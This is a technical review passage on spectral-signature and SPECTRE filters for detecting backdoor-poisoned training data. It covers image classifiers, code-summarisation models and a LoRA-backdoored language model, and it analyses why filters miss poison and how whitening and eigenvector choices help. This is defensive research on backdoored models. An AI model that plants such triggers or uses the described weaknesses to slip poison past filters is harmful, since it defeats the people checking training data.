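A smaller poisoned share may require a larger gap. The table keeps g at 4 and changes only the poisoned share.

| Poisoned share ε | Cut-off t | Recall at g = 4 | Gap needed for 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.01 | 94% | 3.59 |
| 5% | 2.22 | 94% | 3.65 |
| 1% | 2.74 | 89% | 4.07 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 74% | 4.72 |

At a poisoned share of 10%, there are nine clean points for every poisoned one, and at 0.1% there are 999. The budget allows only about 1.5 removals per poisoned point in both cases, so at the smaller share the cut-off has to move outwards to avoid removing too many clean points. More of the poisoned points then stay in the data too. The AUC does not show this effect. For a gap of 4, it is at least 0.98 in every row and highest in the last.

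The gap needed grows slowly, by about 1.1 as the poisoned share falls a hundredfold. Aligning the eigenvector is harder for the defender. With γ at 0.1 and 0.1% poison, the BBP threshold corresponds to a separation of 17.8. The formula gives a gap of zero there, 4 at a separation of 18.1 and about 8 at a separation of 19. In 500 dimensions this whole range falls inside the blurred zone. The formula therefore predicts that the filter will catch either nearly all of the rare poison or almost none, but near the threshold it isn't reliable enough to predict which. Also, only five of the 5,000 points would be poisoned, too few for a large-sample theory.

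### What squaring the score costs

At a separation of 4, removing points only from the poisoned side would raise recall from 86% to 94%. The squared score removes 159 clean points, and about 112 of them are on the side with no poison because the clean mean lies slightly on that side of zero. A one-sided cut would make those removals on the poisoned side instead. In this example, keeping the sign helps about as much as knowing the true direction.

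At a gap of 4, a one-sided cut would raise recall from 94% to 99% when 10% of the data is poisoned, from 89% to 93% when 1% is, and from 74% to 79% when 0.1% is.

To use a one-sided cut, such as the one in *SCRUB-FL*, the defender has to know which side the poison is on. The scores usually reveal this, because a small group far out on one side makes their distribution lopsided. If the clean projections are symmetric, the skewness of all the projections is

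(1 − 2ε)ε(1 − ε)g³ / (1 + ε(1 − ε)g²)^(3/2),

which is positive if v points towards the poison and ε is below one half. At a separation of 4, this is 0.88. With 5,000 normal scores, skewness would vary by only about 0.03 from chance. Even at a separation of 3, where it is 0.21, a defender could orient the eigenvector reliably. Real clean features may be skewed for other reasons, though, and a one-sided cut on the wrong side catches almost no poison.

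The squared score fails completely when half the points are poisoned and both groups are equally far from the mean, as in one of Tamang's tests on CIFAR-10. The poisoned images made up 1%, 5% and 10% of the training set, or 9%, 33% and 50% of the images with the target label. The AUC of the squared score fell from 0.934 to 0.811 and then to 0.545, even though the backdoor worked on 97% of the triggered test images at the highest rate. Tamang reports the last result as unexplained.

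Part of the decline comes from ranking the images within each label and then comparing the ranks across the whole training set. If a third of a label is poisoned, not all of the poison can rank in that label's top few percent, so even a perfect filter would score only 0.96, 0.85 and 0.78. Correcting for this gives an AUC within the target label of about 0.97, 0.94 and 0.58. The first two values imply gaps of about 3.5 and 6.7, so the poison moved farther away as its share grew. At 50%, the model gives an AUC of 0.5 for any gap, which explains most of the collapse. The small excess over 0.5 may come from non-normal scores. Keeping the sign would probably have separated the two groups, but the defender could not have used skewness to tell which was poisoned, because equal groups with the same noise have zero skewness.

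### Other budgets and wrong guesses of ε

The factor of 1.5 is a compromise between recall and precision. The next table shows other budgets for the same case, with γ at 0.1 and 5% poison. Each cell gives recall, then precision.

| Points removed per poisoned point | s = 3 | s = 4 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 29%, 39% | 66%, 87% | 74%, 99% |
| 1 | 35%, 35% | 76%, 76% | 93%, 93% |
| 1.5 | 43%, 28% | 86%, 58% | 98%, 66% |
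| 2 | 49%, 24% | 91%, 45% | 99%, 50% |
| 3 | 58%, 19% | 95%, 32% | >99%, 33% |

With a factor of 1, the filter removes as many points as there are poisoned ones, so each clean point it removes leaves a poisoned one behind. At a separation of 4, with 250 poisoned points, raising the factor from 1 to 1.5 removes another 125 points, of which 25 are poisoned. Raising it again to 2 removes 125 more, of which only 11 are poisoned. Choosing 125 points at random from the whole label would catch about six, so most of the benefit is gone by then. At a separation of 5, a factor of 1.5 catches nearly all the poisoned points, and removing more mainly deletes clean data. These predictions give some support to 1.5 as a default, but don't single it out.

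The first and last rows also show what happens if a defender uses the factor 1.5 with the wrong ε. At a separation of 4, assuming half the true share (the row for 0.75) reduces recall from 86% to 66%. Assuming twice the true share (the row for 3) raises recall to 95% but removes 513 clean points instead of 159, so overestimating ε is safer for a defender who can spare the data.

A very large removal budget can make a useless filter look good. The spectral filter in *art.defences.detector.poison*, a module of the open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, defaults to a poisoned share of 33% and a factor of 1.5, which gives a budget of 49.5% of the points. If the true share is 5%, precision can't exceed about 10%, and removing the same number of points at random would give a recall of 49.5% on average.

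Recall therefore has to be compared with the fraction of samples removed. *PiDAn* (2022) reports a test in which the filter removed a fixed 15% of the samples and caught less than half of the poison in ILSVRC2012, a large photograph collection, and less than 30% in GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign images. Random removal would have caught 15%. If a tenth of the samples were poisoned, these results would correspond to gaps below about 1.8 and 1.1. At gaps this small, removing more samples would have raised recall only slowly.

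### Forecasting recall from the top eigenvalue

The procedure below combines Lee and colleagues' eigenvalue estimates with the recall equations to let a defender predict recall before removing any data.

1. Centre the representations for one label, compute the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, and set γ = d/n.
2. Rescale the eigenvalues so that the noise variance is 1. Lee and colleagues first multiply each eigenvalue by d and divide by the sum of all of them. This makes the spike look slightly too small, because the sum includes the spike itself. They then convert every rescaled eigenvalue above (1 + √γ)² into a spike strength, add these strengths to d to get a better estimate of the total variance, and rescale again until the numbers stop changing.
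3. If no rescaled eigenvalue exceeds (1 + √γ)², stop. The data then give no evidence that the top eigenvector is aligned with any poison, and the forecast is the recall of random removal, 1.5ε.
4. Otherwise, use the strength ℓ of the top spike to calculate q from the overlap formula.
5. Choose a range of plausible values for ε, and for each one calculate g = √(ℓq/(ε(1 − ε))).
6. Solve for the cut-off t and calculate recall.

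For example, suppose that 5,000 points in 500 dimensions have a top eigenvalue of 7.97 and a total of 2,003. The first rescaling gives a top eigenvalue of 1.989 and a spike strength of 0.756. The total variance is then 500.756 instead of 500, which raises the spike strength to 0.760, and further rounds hardly change it. This gives a q of 0.73. The forecast still depends heavily on ε:

| Assumed ε | Score gap g | Forecast recall | Expected skewness of the projections |
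|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.3 | >99% | 1.46 |
| 5% | 3.4 | 86% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 69% | 0.57 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 58% | 0.32 |

At a fixed top eigenvalue, rarer poison is easier to filter, because a smaller group has to lie farther away to produce the same eigenvalue. This is the opposite of the result at a fixed gap. A wrong ε therefore affects both the predicted recall and the removal budget. A defender who assumes ε is 5% expects to catch 86% of the poison. If the true share is 10%, the gap is smaller than expected and the budget is too small, so the filter catches only 49%.

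The defender can use the last column to narrow down ε. The skewness of the projections doesn't depend on their scale, so the defender can calculate it from the training data and compare it with the table. With 5,000 points, the four values are easy to tell apart if the clean scores are symmetric.

The overlap estimate works well on data that fit the model. Lee and colleagues simulated data sets with two spikes and a noise standard deviation of 2, so that the rescaling would matter. For the weaker spike, which was two to three times as strong as the threshold, they estimated the cosine between the sample and true eigenvectors from the eigenvalues alone. With 100 points in 100 dimensions, the estimates averaged 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with an average of 0.81 for the actual cosines. With 100 points in 50,000 dimensions, both averaged 0.24, and the estimates had a standard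 deviation of 0.04.

For poisoned data, the forecast also assumes that the noise is isotropic and roughly normal, with the same spread for clean and poisoned points. The poison must form a single group and cause the largest spike. If the clean points cause a stronger spike, the procedure forecasts high recall for the wrong direction, even when the label contains no poison.

The noise edge is the weakest part of the procedure on real data. *Spectrum Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies the covariance structure of neural networks for private training, mapped the BBP transition on simulated data with d/n of 0.191. The BBP threshold is a spike strength of 0.44 at that ratio, but with a safety margin for finite samples, the test first detected the spike at about 0.96. For matrices from real networks, the bulk eigenvalues didn't have the shape the threshold formula assumes, so the formula gave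 no calibrated way to tell a spike from noise. Projecting held-out points onto the eigenvector avoids that assumption, but it can't show whether the structure it finds is poison.

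## 2021: tests with fewer poisons and misaligned eigenvectors

Forecasting recall from the top eigenvalue assumes that the poison causes the largest spike in the data. Hayase and colleagues tested the top-eigenvector filter on attacks where this assumption often fails, as a baseline for their own defence, SPECTRE. They copied the setup of Tran and colleagues, with CIFAR-10 images, a 32-layer ResNet and a single coloured pixel as the trigger, but used far fewer poisoned images. In the main experiments, the poisoned images were trucks labelled as deer, mixed with 5,000 clean images of deer. Each image's representation had 4,096 numbers.

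The filter removed 1.5 times as many images as were poisoned, all from the deer label. This setting favours the defender, who would normally have to guess how many images were poisoned.

### From 500 poisoned images to 125

| Poisoned images | Images removed | Poison removed | Recall | Precision | Poison removed by random choice, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 750 | 471 | 94% | 63% | 68 |
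| 250 | 375 | 103 | 41% | 27% | 18 |
| 125 | 187 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 4.6 |

Without filtering, the backdoor worked on 94%, 89% and 63% of the triggered test images in these three cases. The filter therefore failed at poison levels high enough to produce a usable backdoor. With 250 poisoned images, it missed 147, and after retraining the backdoor still worked 88% of the time.

The basic model roughly predicts how the filter's recall collapses as the number of poisoned images falls. By the recall equations, removing 471 of 500 poisoned images implies a score gap of about 4.0, which in 4,096 dimensions of round noise requires a separation of about 5. If the separation stayed at 5 with 250 poisoned images, the filter should have caught about 160 of them. It caught 103, perhaps because a weaker backdoor also moves the poisoned images less far from the clean ones. At the same separation, the BBP threshold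 would be about 190 poisoned images. With 125, the poison is below the threshold, so the model predicts that the filter will catch four or five, as random removal would, but it caught none.

### Fewer than chance

The basic model can't explain the difference between zero and four or five, small as it looks. Below the threshold, poisoned and clean points should have nearly the same distribution of scores, so on average the filter can't do worse than random removal.

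A random choice of 187 images would miss all 125 poisoned ones about 1% of the time, so this result alone could be bad luck. But Hayase and colleagues found that the filter also did worse than random removal in other attacks. In one, they split 250 poisoned images into three groups, each with a different trigger pixel. The filter again caught none, which would happen less than once in 100 million random removals. When the trigger was a faint pattern of stripes, the filter caught 19 of 500 poisoned images, 2 of 250 and 0 of 125, while random removal would have caught about 68, 18 and 5.

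Recall can fall below chance only if the poisoned points lie closer to the mean along the top eigenvector than the clean points do. The simplest explanation is that clean deer vary a lot along this eigenvector and the poisoned trucks don't. If the scores are normally distributed, catching none of the 250 poisoned points is plausible only if their spread along the eigenvector is at most about 70% of the clean spread.

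An artificial example, like the earlier one with light and dark backgrounds, shows how this can happen. Suppose the clean deer have a variance of 5 along the background direction and 1 in every other direction, including Δ. The poisoned trucks have a variance of 1 in every direction and lie 10 units away along Δ. With unlimited data and a poisoned share equal to 500 trucks among 5,000 deer, the variance along Δ is 9.3, so the top eigenvector points along Δ. With the share for 250 trucks, the variance along Δ is 5.5, nearly equal to the variance along the background direction. With the share for 125 trucks, it is only 3.4, so the top eigenvector points along the background direction. The filter's cut-off is then about 4.7 units from the mean in that direction, and a truck would almost never be that far out. The filter removes 187 deer with unusual backgrounds and no trucks, even though the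 trucks are ten standard deviations away along Δ.

Below-chance recall is therefore a useful diagnostic for researchers, who know which images they poisoned. Recall close to the fraction of points removed suggests that the eigenvector is mostly noise, and collecting more data with the same poisoned share should help. Recall well below that fraction suggests that the eigenvector follows variation in the clean data, and more data won't help because even the true covariance has the wrong top eigenvector.

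Hayase and colleagues give the same explanation for the failures. When they plotted 250 poisoned images with two triggers along the data's two leading directions, the poison was indistinguishable from the clean images. The data varied much less in the plane that best separated the groups, so that plane was hard to find. Tran and colleagues had already written that their method depends on poisoned images differing from clean images by much more than clean images differ from one another.

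If the distance between the group means and the spread within the groups stay at the values estimated earlier from measurements, the variance along Δ drops below that of the widest clean direction when there are fewer than about 230 planes labelled as birds, or about 80 cars labelled as cats. There are no such measurements for the trucks labelled as deer, but a collapse between 500 and 125 trucks is consistent with this range.

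With 500 striped images, the backdoor worked on 97.5% of triggered test images, but the filter caught only 4% of the poison. In 2018, the filter had missed the most poison in the attacks with the weakest backdoors, where missed poison did less harm.

### Rescaling the clean variation

Whitening shrinks the wide clean directions that can hide the poison by rescaling the data so that the clean points have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the artificial example with 125 trucks, it reduces the background variance from 5 to 1 and leaves the variance along Δ at 3.4, so the top eigenvector aligns with Δ.

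The defender doesn't know which points are clean, so SPECTRE has to estimate their covariance from the contaminated data. It first keeps only a limited number of leading directions, because there are too few images to reliably estimate a covariance in 4,096 dimensions. It then applies the robust estimators that Diakonikolas and colleagues developed in 2017, whitens the data with the result and computes outlier scores. In tests with the single-pixel trigger, SPECTRE removed all 500 poisoned images, 249 of 250, 122 of 125, 59 of 62 and 30 of 31. It removed none of 15, but the backdoor didn't work with so few poisoned images.

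Hayase and colleagues also ran SPECTRE with parts of the method left out. Of the 125 single-pixel poisoned images, the version without whitening removed none. Whitening with the ordinary covariance of all the images, clean and poisoned, removed 51. This equalizes the variance of the whole mixture in every direction, which erases the peak that the poison causes. Whitening with the robust estimate removed 124 in this comparison.

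This result is stronger evidence against the round-noise explanation than the zero alone. If the clean noise were already round, whitening would change almost nothing, and poison below the BBP threshold would stay hidden. Whitening instead exposed nearly all the poison, so the representations contained enough information to find it, but the top eigenvector pointed in a different direction.

Whitening also makes the cut-off more predictable. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training*, a 2022 paper on models trained across many devices, analyses the squared projection after whitening, for clean data with a variance of 1 in every direction. A filter that removes 1.5ε of the data must remove a clean share between 0.5ε and 1.5ε. With 5% poison and unlimited, normally distributed clean data, the cut-off therefore lies between about 1.8 and 2.2 standard deviations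 from the clean mean, whatever the poison looks like. Without whitening, a direction in which the clean data varies widely can push the cut-off much farther out.

### An eigenvector 36 degrees from the true direction

Whitening does not guarantee a well-aligned eigenvector. Hayase and colleagues report the angle between the top eigenvector of the whitened data and the line between the two group means for only one case, the attack with one pixel and 500 images. The angle was 35.7 degrees, which corresponds to a squared overlap q of 0.66.

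Scoring the whitened points by their squared projection on this eigenvector left 118 of the 500 poisoned images in the data, for a recall of 76% and a precision of 51%. The original filter, which did not use whitening, left 29. Scoring each whitened point by its squared length, without using an eigenvector, left three.

In the basic model, this combination of results is practically impossible. A recall of 76% implies a score gap of about 2.8, and dividing by √q gives a separation of about 3.5. When both groups have the same isotropic Gaussian noise, the best possible score is the signed projection on the true direction, which would still miss about 16 of the 500 images on average at this separation. Squared length should do worse because it adds noise from every other direction.

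Lack of data is also unlikely to have caused the misalignment. If 100 dimensions remained after the reduction, the overlap formula would predict an angle of about 11 degrees at this separation. This estimate is rough because SPECTRE chose the dimensions using the same data, but it is far below 36 degrees.

The assumption that fails is equal noise in the two groups. Hayase and colleagues found that the whitened poisoned images had high variance in many directions. The covariance identity of Tran and colleagues, which allows each group its own covariance, shows why this matters. After perfect whitening, the clean covariance is the identity matrix I, so

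Σ = (1 − ε)I + ε[Σ_poisoned + (1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ].

The first term is the same in every direction, so the top eigenvector of Σ is the top eigenvector of the matrix in square brackets. Its direction depends on both the spread of the poison and the distance between the groups. With a separation of 3.5, a poisoned share of 1/11, and poison that has the same variance as the clean points along Δ, the top eigenvector points in a perpendicular direction instead of along Δ if the poison's standard deviation in that direction is more than about 3.5 times the clean one. If the poison varies most in a direction that is neither parallel nor perpendicular to Δ, the eigenvector tilts towards that direction.

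The poisoned share has little effect on this comparison, since it appears inside the brackets only as 1 − ε. Unlike in the basic model, adding more data or more similar poisoned images would not bring the eigenvector much closer to Δ.

The poisoned points lie far out in many directions at once, which misdirects the eigenvector but makes the points easy to find by length. In weaker attacks, the poison stands out in fewer directions, and length becomes a poor score. SPECTRE uses a compromise based on the outlier detection method in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019). The score is a weighted sum of the squared projections on all the remaining directions, with more weight on those with higher variance. At the setting SPECTRE uses, the top direction gets about 55 times the weight of a direction with a variance of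 1.

The table gives the number of poisoned images left after whitening and removal.

| Attack | Squared length | Quantum-entropy score | Squared projection on the top eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 images | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Two pixels, 250 images | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Three pixels, 62 images | 22 | 5 | 5 |

In all three attacks, the weighted score did at least as well as the better of the other two. In the third, the poison varied strongly in only one direction, and the top eigenvector matched the separating direction well. The counts aren't perfectly stable, however. For two pixels and 250 images, the same score missed 30 images in this comparison but 13 in the full results of Hayase and colleagues.

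### Did filtering strengthen the backdoor?

When the training set contained 125 images poisoned with a single-pixel trigger, the filter removed 187 clean deer images and none of the poisoned ones. After Hayase and colleagues retrained the network, the backdoor's success rate rose from 0.63 to 0.83, which they attribute to the removal of clean images.

Removing only clean images raises the share of poison in the label, which is a reason to expect some effect in this direction. But the share rose only from 2.44% to 2.53%, which seems too little to explain such a large change. The filter also removed the deer images that were most unusual along its chosen direction, and losing those might matter more than losing random ones, though no experiment tested this.

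Chance is a more likely explanation. Hayase and colleagues trained one network on each poisoned dataset and retrained once for each defence. Their other results include equally large changes in the opposite direction. For example, with 125 images divided among three pixels, the filter again removed no poison, but the success rate fell from 0.62 to 0.35.

Success rates are probably least stable when there is just enough poison for a backdoor to form. In *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, Hayase and Oh (2022) describe trucks and deer as a relatively difficult pair to backdoor because the two classes are easy to tell apart. For this pair, 125 poisoned images with a single-pixel trigger may well be in that range.

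Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured this instability in a very different system, a small language model fine-tuned to recognise malicious prompts. Three training runs for each number of poisoned examples gave consistent results when the backdoor was well established, but in the transition zone the standard deviation between runs reached 0.22. Each run also poisoned a different random set of examples, so not all of this variation comes from training. If the image networks varied as much, two independent runs would typically differ by about 0.3, and a rise of 0.2 would not be unusual.

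The other label pairs don't show a similar rise. Hayase and colleagues repeated the test with 125 single-pixel images for nine more pairs. For two of them, cars labelled as horses and birds labelled as dogs, the published results without a defence are identical in every entry, probably because of a copying error. Among the remaining seven, the largest increase after filtering was 0.005, but those backdoors already worked at least 90% of the time, so their success rates had little room to rise. The safest reading is that the filter failed to weaken the backdoor. Repeated training runs would be needed to determine whether it made the backdoor stronger.

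### How far the explanation holds

The collapse in recall is much better established than the rise in backdoor success. It appears in most of the ten label pairs, each with its own trained network. With 500 single-pixel poisoned images, the filter caught between 195 and 491. With 125, it caught at most 15 in nine of the pairs, including five where it caught none. The exception was birds labelled as dogs, where it caught 94. In label-consistent attacks, where the poisoned images carry their correct label, recall also fell from very high to near zero between one poison count and the next. For one type of these attacks, the filter caught all the poisoned images when there were 250, but only one when there were 125.

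The bird exception fits Hayase and colleagues' explanation reasonably well, because under that explanation the outcome should depend on how much the clean images of the target label vary and in which directions. A threshold that depends only on the number of points and dimensions would be about the same for every pair with the same separation. But they didn't publish the clean variances or the angles for these pairs, so readers can't check whether the filter failed in exactly the pairs where the clean images varied more along some direction than the poisoned images did along theirs.

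Whitening also fails in some cases. With 125 poisoned images, each carrying one of three trigger pixels, SPECTRE caught none of the deer labelled as cars, none of the frogs labelled as birds and one of the dogs labelled as cats. The backdoors worked on 21% to 54% of test images with all three pixels. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had merged the poisoned and clean representations before the layer they examined. If so, the two groups overlap at that layer, and a better estimate of the direction can't separate them.

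The exact counts may also depend on the network. *Just Rotate it*, a 2022 study that used rotation as the trigger, found that the separation between poisoned and clean representations varied with the network's random starting values, which made defences work inconsistently. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, a 2020 benchmark, found that the success rates of poisoning attacks depend heavily on the pair of classes, and that papers often report very few trials because each one takes a lot of computation.

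Results on other datasets suggest that the filter's failures aren't limited to CIFAR-10. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) retested about 15 backdoor defences on three other image datasets, with poison rates from 0.5% to 20%. The spectral filter usually preserved accuracy on clean images but often left the backdoor working. The tests measured only the final behaviour of the retrained networks, so they don't show whether the filter failed because the eigenvector followed clean variation, because the poison's own spread tilted it, or because the clean and poisoned groups overlapped.

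## 2021 to 2026: how much to remove, and along how many directions

Anyone running the filter must choose how many points to remove and how many eigenvectors to score them on. The 2018 algorithm removed 1.5 points for each assumed poisoned point and used one eigenvector, and later studies varied both numbers.

### When the amount removed hardly matters

Hayase and colleagues kept the factor of 1.5 for their defence, SPECTRE, but also tested removing anywhere from zero to twice as many images as there were poisons. They did this for three attacks, with 500, 250 and 125 poisoned images. Recall rose until the number of images removed matched the number of poisons, then changed little. In their full results at a factor of 1.5, SPECTRE caught 100%, 95% and 98% of the poison in these attacks.

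The slope of such a curve is the increase in recall when the defender removes one more point per poisoned point, which equals the share of those extra points that are poisoned. With a perfect ranking, the defender removes only poisoned points until none are left, so recall rises in proportion to the number removed until it reaches 100%.

Recall nearly plateaus when the score gap is large. At 5% poison and a gap of 6, the basic model gives a recall of 98.6% when the filter removes as many points as are poisoned, so removing more can add at most 1.4 percentage points. At a gap of 1.8, recall doesn't plateau but rises from 35% to 49% when the filter removes twice as many points, because about one in seven of the extra points is poisoned.

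But a flat curve alone doesn't show that a filter works. A random ranking at 5% poison also gives a nearly flat curve, with recall rising only from 5% to 10%, so the height of the curve matters too. The published curve is for SPECTRE's scores, which are computed after whitening. Hayase and colleagues didn't plot one for the plain top-eigenvector filter. When that filter caught 103 of 250 poisoned trucks, its recall corresponded to a gap of about 1.8, where the amount removed matters a great deal.

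### 252 settings on code models

The largest test of these choices is *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, by Le, Le-Cong and colleagues. They studied models that summarise Python functions in a sentence. The attacker inserts a trigger into some training functions and replaces their summaries with the same sentence, which says the function loads safely from disk. The trigger is either the same piece of code every time (fixed), randomly generated code (grammatical), or a change of names adapted to each function (adaptive). They tested each trigger with 1%, 5% and 10% of the data poisoned, and without a defence all nine attacks succeeded every time.

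Le and colleagues ran the filter in 28 configurations against each attack, for a total of 252 settings. Each configuration used 1, 2, 3, 10, 15, 20 or 50 eigenvectors, took representations from CodeBERT or CodeT5, and removed 10% or 15% of the data. After each removal they retrained the model and measured how often the trigger still worked. This took 1,260 hours on A100 graphics processors.

Attack success averaged 78% after removing 10% of the data and 67% after removing 15%. Summary quality hardly changed. The 95% confidence intervals (about ±7 points) overlap slightly, but a drop is expected because removing more points from the same ranking can't reduce recall.

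At 10% poison, these two percentages correspond to 1 and 1.5 removals per poisoned example. At 5% they correspond to 2 and 3, and at 1% to 10 and 15. The basic model predicts that the larger budget helps most at 10% poison, where under the smaller budget every clean example removed leaves a poisoned one in the data. With poison held at 5% and a separation of 4, going from 1 to 1.5 removals per poisoned example raises recall by 10 points, and going from 2 to 3 raises it by 4. The published averages combine all three rates, so they don't show whether the code models follow this pattern.

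Earlier studies of code models usually used ten eigenvectors and removed 1.5 examples for every poisoned one. The table compares attack success under that setting with attack success under the best of the 28 configurations. With 1% of the data poisoned, both settings reduced attack success to zero for all three triggers.

| Trigger | 5% poison, usual | 5% poison, best | 10% poison, usual | 10% poison, best |
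|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 98% | 28% | 100% | 42% |
| Grammatical | 100% | 4% | 100% | 99% |
| Adaptive | 0% | 0% | 39% | 14% |

Le and colleagues report that the best configuration lowers attack success by an average of 42 points in the six attacks where the usual setting is suboptimal. In one of those six, the two settings tie on attack success, and the average over all nine attacks is 28 points. They picked the best configuration after seeing the results, which a defender can't do.

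### One eigenvector or fifty

The number of eigenvectors, k, made the most striking difference, but only at the lowest poisoning rate.

| Poisoned share | Attack success, k = 1 to 3 | Attack success, k = 10 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% ± 3 | 11% ± 7 |
| 5% | 76% ± 12 | 82% ± 10 |
| 10% | 90% ± 8 | 92% ± 6 |

Le and colleagues conclude that filtering rare poison requires many eigenvectors and filtering common poison requires few. The claim about rare poison is well supported, but the claim about common poison rests on differences of 6 and 2 points, which are smaller than the uncertainties.

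The order of the eigenvalues explains the result at 1%. If the separation is 8 at every poisoning rate, the variance along Δ, in units of σ², is 6.8 at 10% poison, 4.0 at 5% and 1.6 at 1%. If clean code also varies along five other directions, with variances of 6, 5, 3, 2.5 and 2, then given enough data the poison's eigenvector ranks first at 10%, third at 5% and sixth at 1%. A filter that uses three eigenvectors would include it at 10% and 5% but miss it at 1%, where even removing 15 points per poisoned example wouldn't help much.

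Some of the clean variation may simply be differences in function length. With CodeT5, the poisoned functions that the filter missed were shorter on average than those it caught, while with CodeBERT they were longer.

Choi and Marron (2019), in *Theory of high-dimensional outliers*, simulated a case in which no single eigenvector finds the outliers. They drew 200 points in 3,000 dimensions. All points varied along nine main directions, with variances from 3,000 to 40. Along a tenth direction, each point had a 2% chance of being drawn with variance 2,000 and was otherwise drawn with variance 1. The sample contained four outliers. The overall variance along the tenth direction was about 41, nearly equal to that of the weakest main direction.

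The first ten sample eigenvectors had a combined squared overlap of 0.88 with the outlier direction. The first two contributed almost nothing, the third contributed 0.10, and the rest was spread over the fourth to tenth, none of which exceeded 0.22. With only four outliers, the variance along their direction depends heavily on chance. Combining the published overlaps and eigenvalues gives a variance of about 78 in this sample, which is in the middle of the main variances, and eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues mix easily.

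Including the right direction isn't always enough, because filters usually combine k eigenvectors by adding up the squared projections. In this simulation, the two widest directions alone would contribute about 4,000 to the sum for an average point, with a standard deviation of about 4,500. The outlier direction would add only about 2,000 for an outlier. The sum would therefore find few of the outliers unless the defender first rescaled the directions, as whitening does. In the code models, adding up ten or more directions worked well at 1%, so the clean variances must have been less uneven or the poison farther out. Le and colleagues don't report the eigenvalues, so we can't tell which.

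Extra directions also add noise to every score, and this noise does more harm when the removal budget is small. The next table assumes that the poison lies 5 standard deviations away along one of the k directions and that the noise is equal in all of them.

| | k = 1 (the right one) | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, 1% poisoned, 15% removed | >99% | 99% | 84% |
| Recall, 10% poisoned, 15% removed | 99% | 91% | 66% |

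At 1% poison, the filter can remove 15 examples for each poisoned one, so using ten directions barely lowers recall. At 10%, it can remove only 1.5 for each, and the same ten directions lower recall by 8 points. If using few eigenvectors has a small advantage at high poisoning rates, this would explain it.

The image experiments of Hayase and colleagues show a similar pattern. Before whitening, SPECTRE keeps only the k leading directions. k had to be at most about 55 for one attack with 500 poisoned images, but at least 85 for another with 31 images split between two trigger pixels. Across their attacks, SPECTRE with k fixed at 20 removed 77% of the poison on average but none in the worst case. With k fixed at 100, it removed 87% on average and 4% in the worst case.

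SPECTRE therefore chooses k automatically. It runs the filter for each candidate k, whitens all the points with the covariance of those the filter kept, and picks the k that gives the highest average outlier score, because poison should stand out most when the covariance comes from clean points alone. This removed 98% of the poison on average and 87% in the worst case, almost as much as choosing the best k knowing which points were poisoned.

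Le and colleagues suggest choosing k from a rough estimate of the poisoning rate. When a poisoned model summarised test data poisoned at the same rate, its score for matching the reference summaries rose from 17.7 to about 26 at 10% poison, and to between 21 and 22 at 5%. At 1% it stayed between 17.4 and 19.5. An unexpectedly good test score would therefore suggest a high poisoning rate, but only if the attacker has also poisoned the test data.

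An attacker who uses several triggers can force the defender to use more directions. If the poison splits into j equal groups in perpendicular directions at the same separation, each group contributes only about 1/j of the original spike strength. *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (2026) reports that a single leading eigenvector only partly flags such attacks. Its defence uses 18 directions, a number chosen by how evenly the variance is spread, and reduces attack success to 1.15% on validation data. But it estimates those directions from examples known to carry the trigger, which defenders rarely have.

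### The poison that remains

Measuring recall in experiments takes little compute because it doesn't require retraining. But Le and colleagues found that its Spearman rank correlation with the defence's success after retraining was only 0.31 over all settings. The correlation for the clean share of the remaining data was 0.76, and they recommend using that measure instead of recall.

The two measures are closely related. Let R be recall and f the fraction of all points that the filter removes. Of n points, εn(1 − R) poisoned ones remain among n(1 − f) in total, so the poisoned share of what remains is

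ε′ = ε(1 − R)/(1 − f),

and the clean share is 1 − ε′. For a fixed ε and f, this is a straight line in R. Recall and the clean share then rank all configurations in exactly the same order, and must have the same rank correlation with anything else.

The study used two values of f, 0.10 and 0.15, which makes little difference. The table gives ε′ at a recall of 90%.

| Poisoned share before filtering | ε′, 10% removed | ε′, 15% removed |
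|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.12% |
| 5% | 0.56% | 0.59% |
| 10% | 1.11% | 1.18% |

The columns differ by 6%, but the first and last rows differ tenfold, so when all the settings are pooled, the clean share mostly reflects the original poisoning rate. Attack success after filtering was also higher at the higher rates. The two can therefore correlate strongly even if the clean share is no better than recall at choosing between configurations. A defender has one dataset with one poisoning rate, so the relevant comparison is within each rate.

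At 1% poison, the published rank correlations are 0.86 for recall and 0.87 for the clean share, as the formula predicts. But they are −0.05 and 0.57 at 5% poison, and 0.01 and 0.57 at 10%. These values are possible only if recall and the clean share correlate with each other at no more than about 0.80 at 5% poison and 0.83 at 10%. For a fixed ε, recall and the clean share can rank two settings in opposite orders only if the settings' miss rates are within 6% of each other. If one setting removes 10% of the data and misses 20% of the poison, a setting that removes 15% would have to miss between 18.9% and 20% for the two rankings to disagree.

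Many swaps could occur if many of the settings did no better than random removal. Randomly removing 10% or 15% of the data gives a recall of 10% or 15% but leaves the poisoned share unchanged. Recall therefore rises with the amount removed while the clean share stays the same, which is an advantage of the clean share. The swaps could also have occurred because triggers with the same nominal rate ended up in different numbers of functions, or because of an error in the calculation. The published tables aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

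Le and colleagues also use the clean share to explain why removing 10% sometimes worked better than removing 15%. Removing 15% lowers the clean share only if the extra 5% contains a smaller fraction of poison than the data that remain. Even if the extra 5% contains no poison, ε′ rises by only 6%, for instance from 0.50% to 0.53%. Random differences between training runs seem a more likely explanation.

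Accurately measuring the remaining poison isn't enough to predict whether the backdoor survives. At 5% poison, the best configurations that removed 15% of the data left poisoned shares of 0.17%, 0.31% and 0.33% for the fixed, grammatical and adaptive triggers, or recalls of 97%, 95% and 94% by the formula. The best attack success rates were 28%, 4% and 0%, so the trigger with the least poison left still worked most often.

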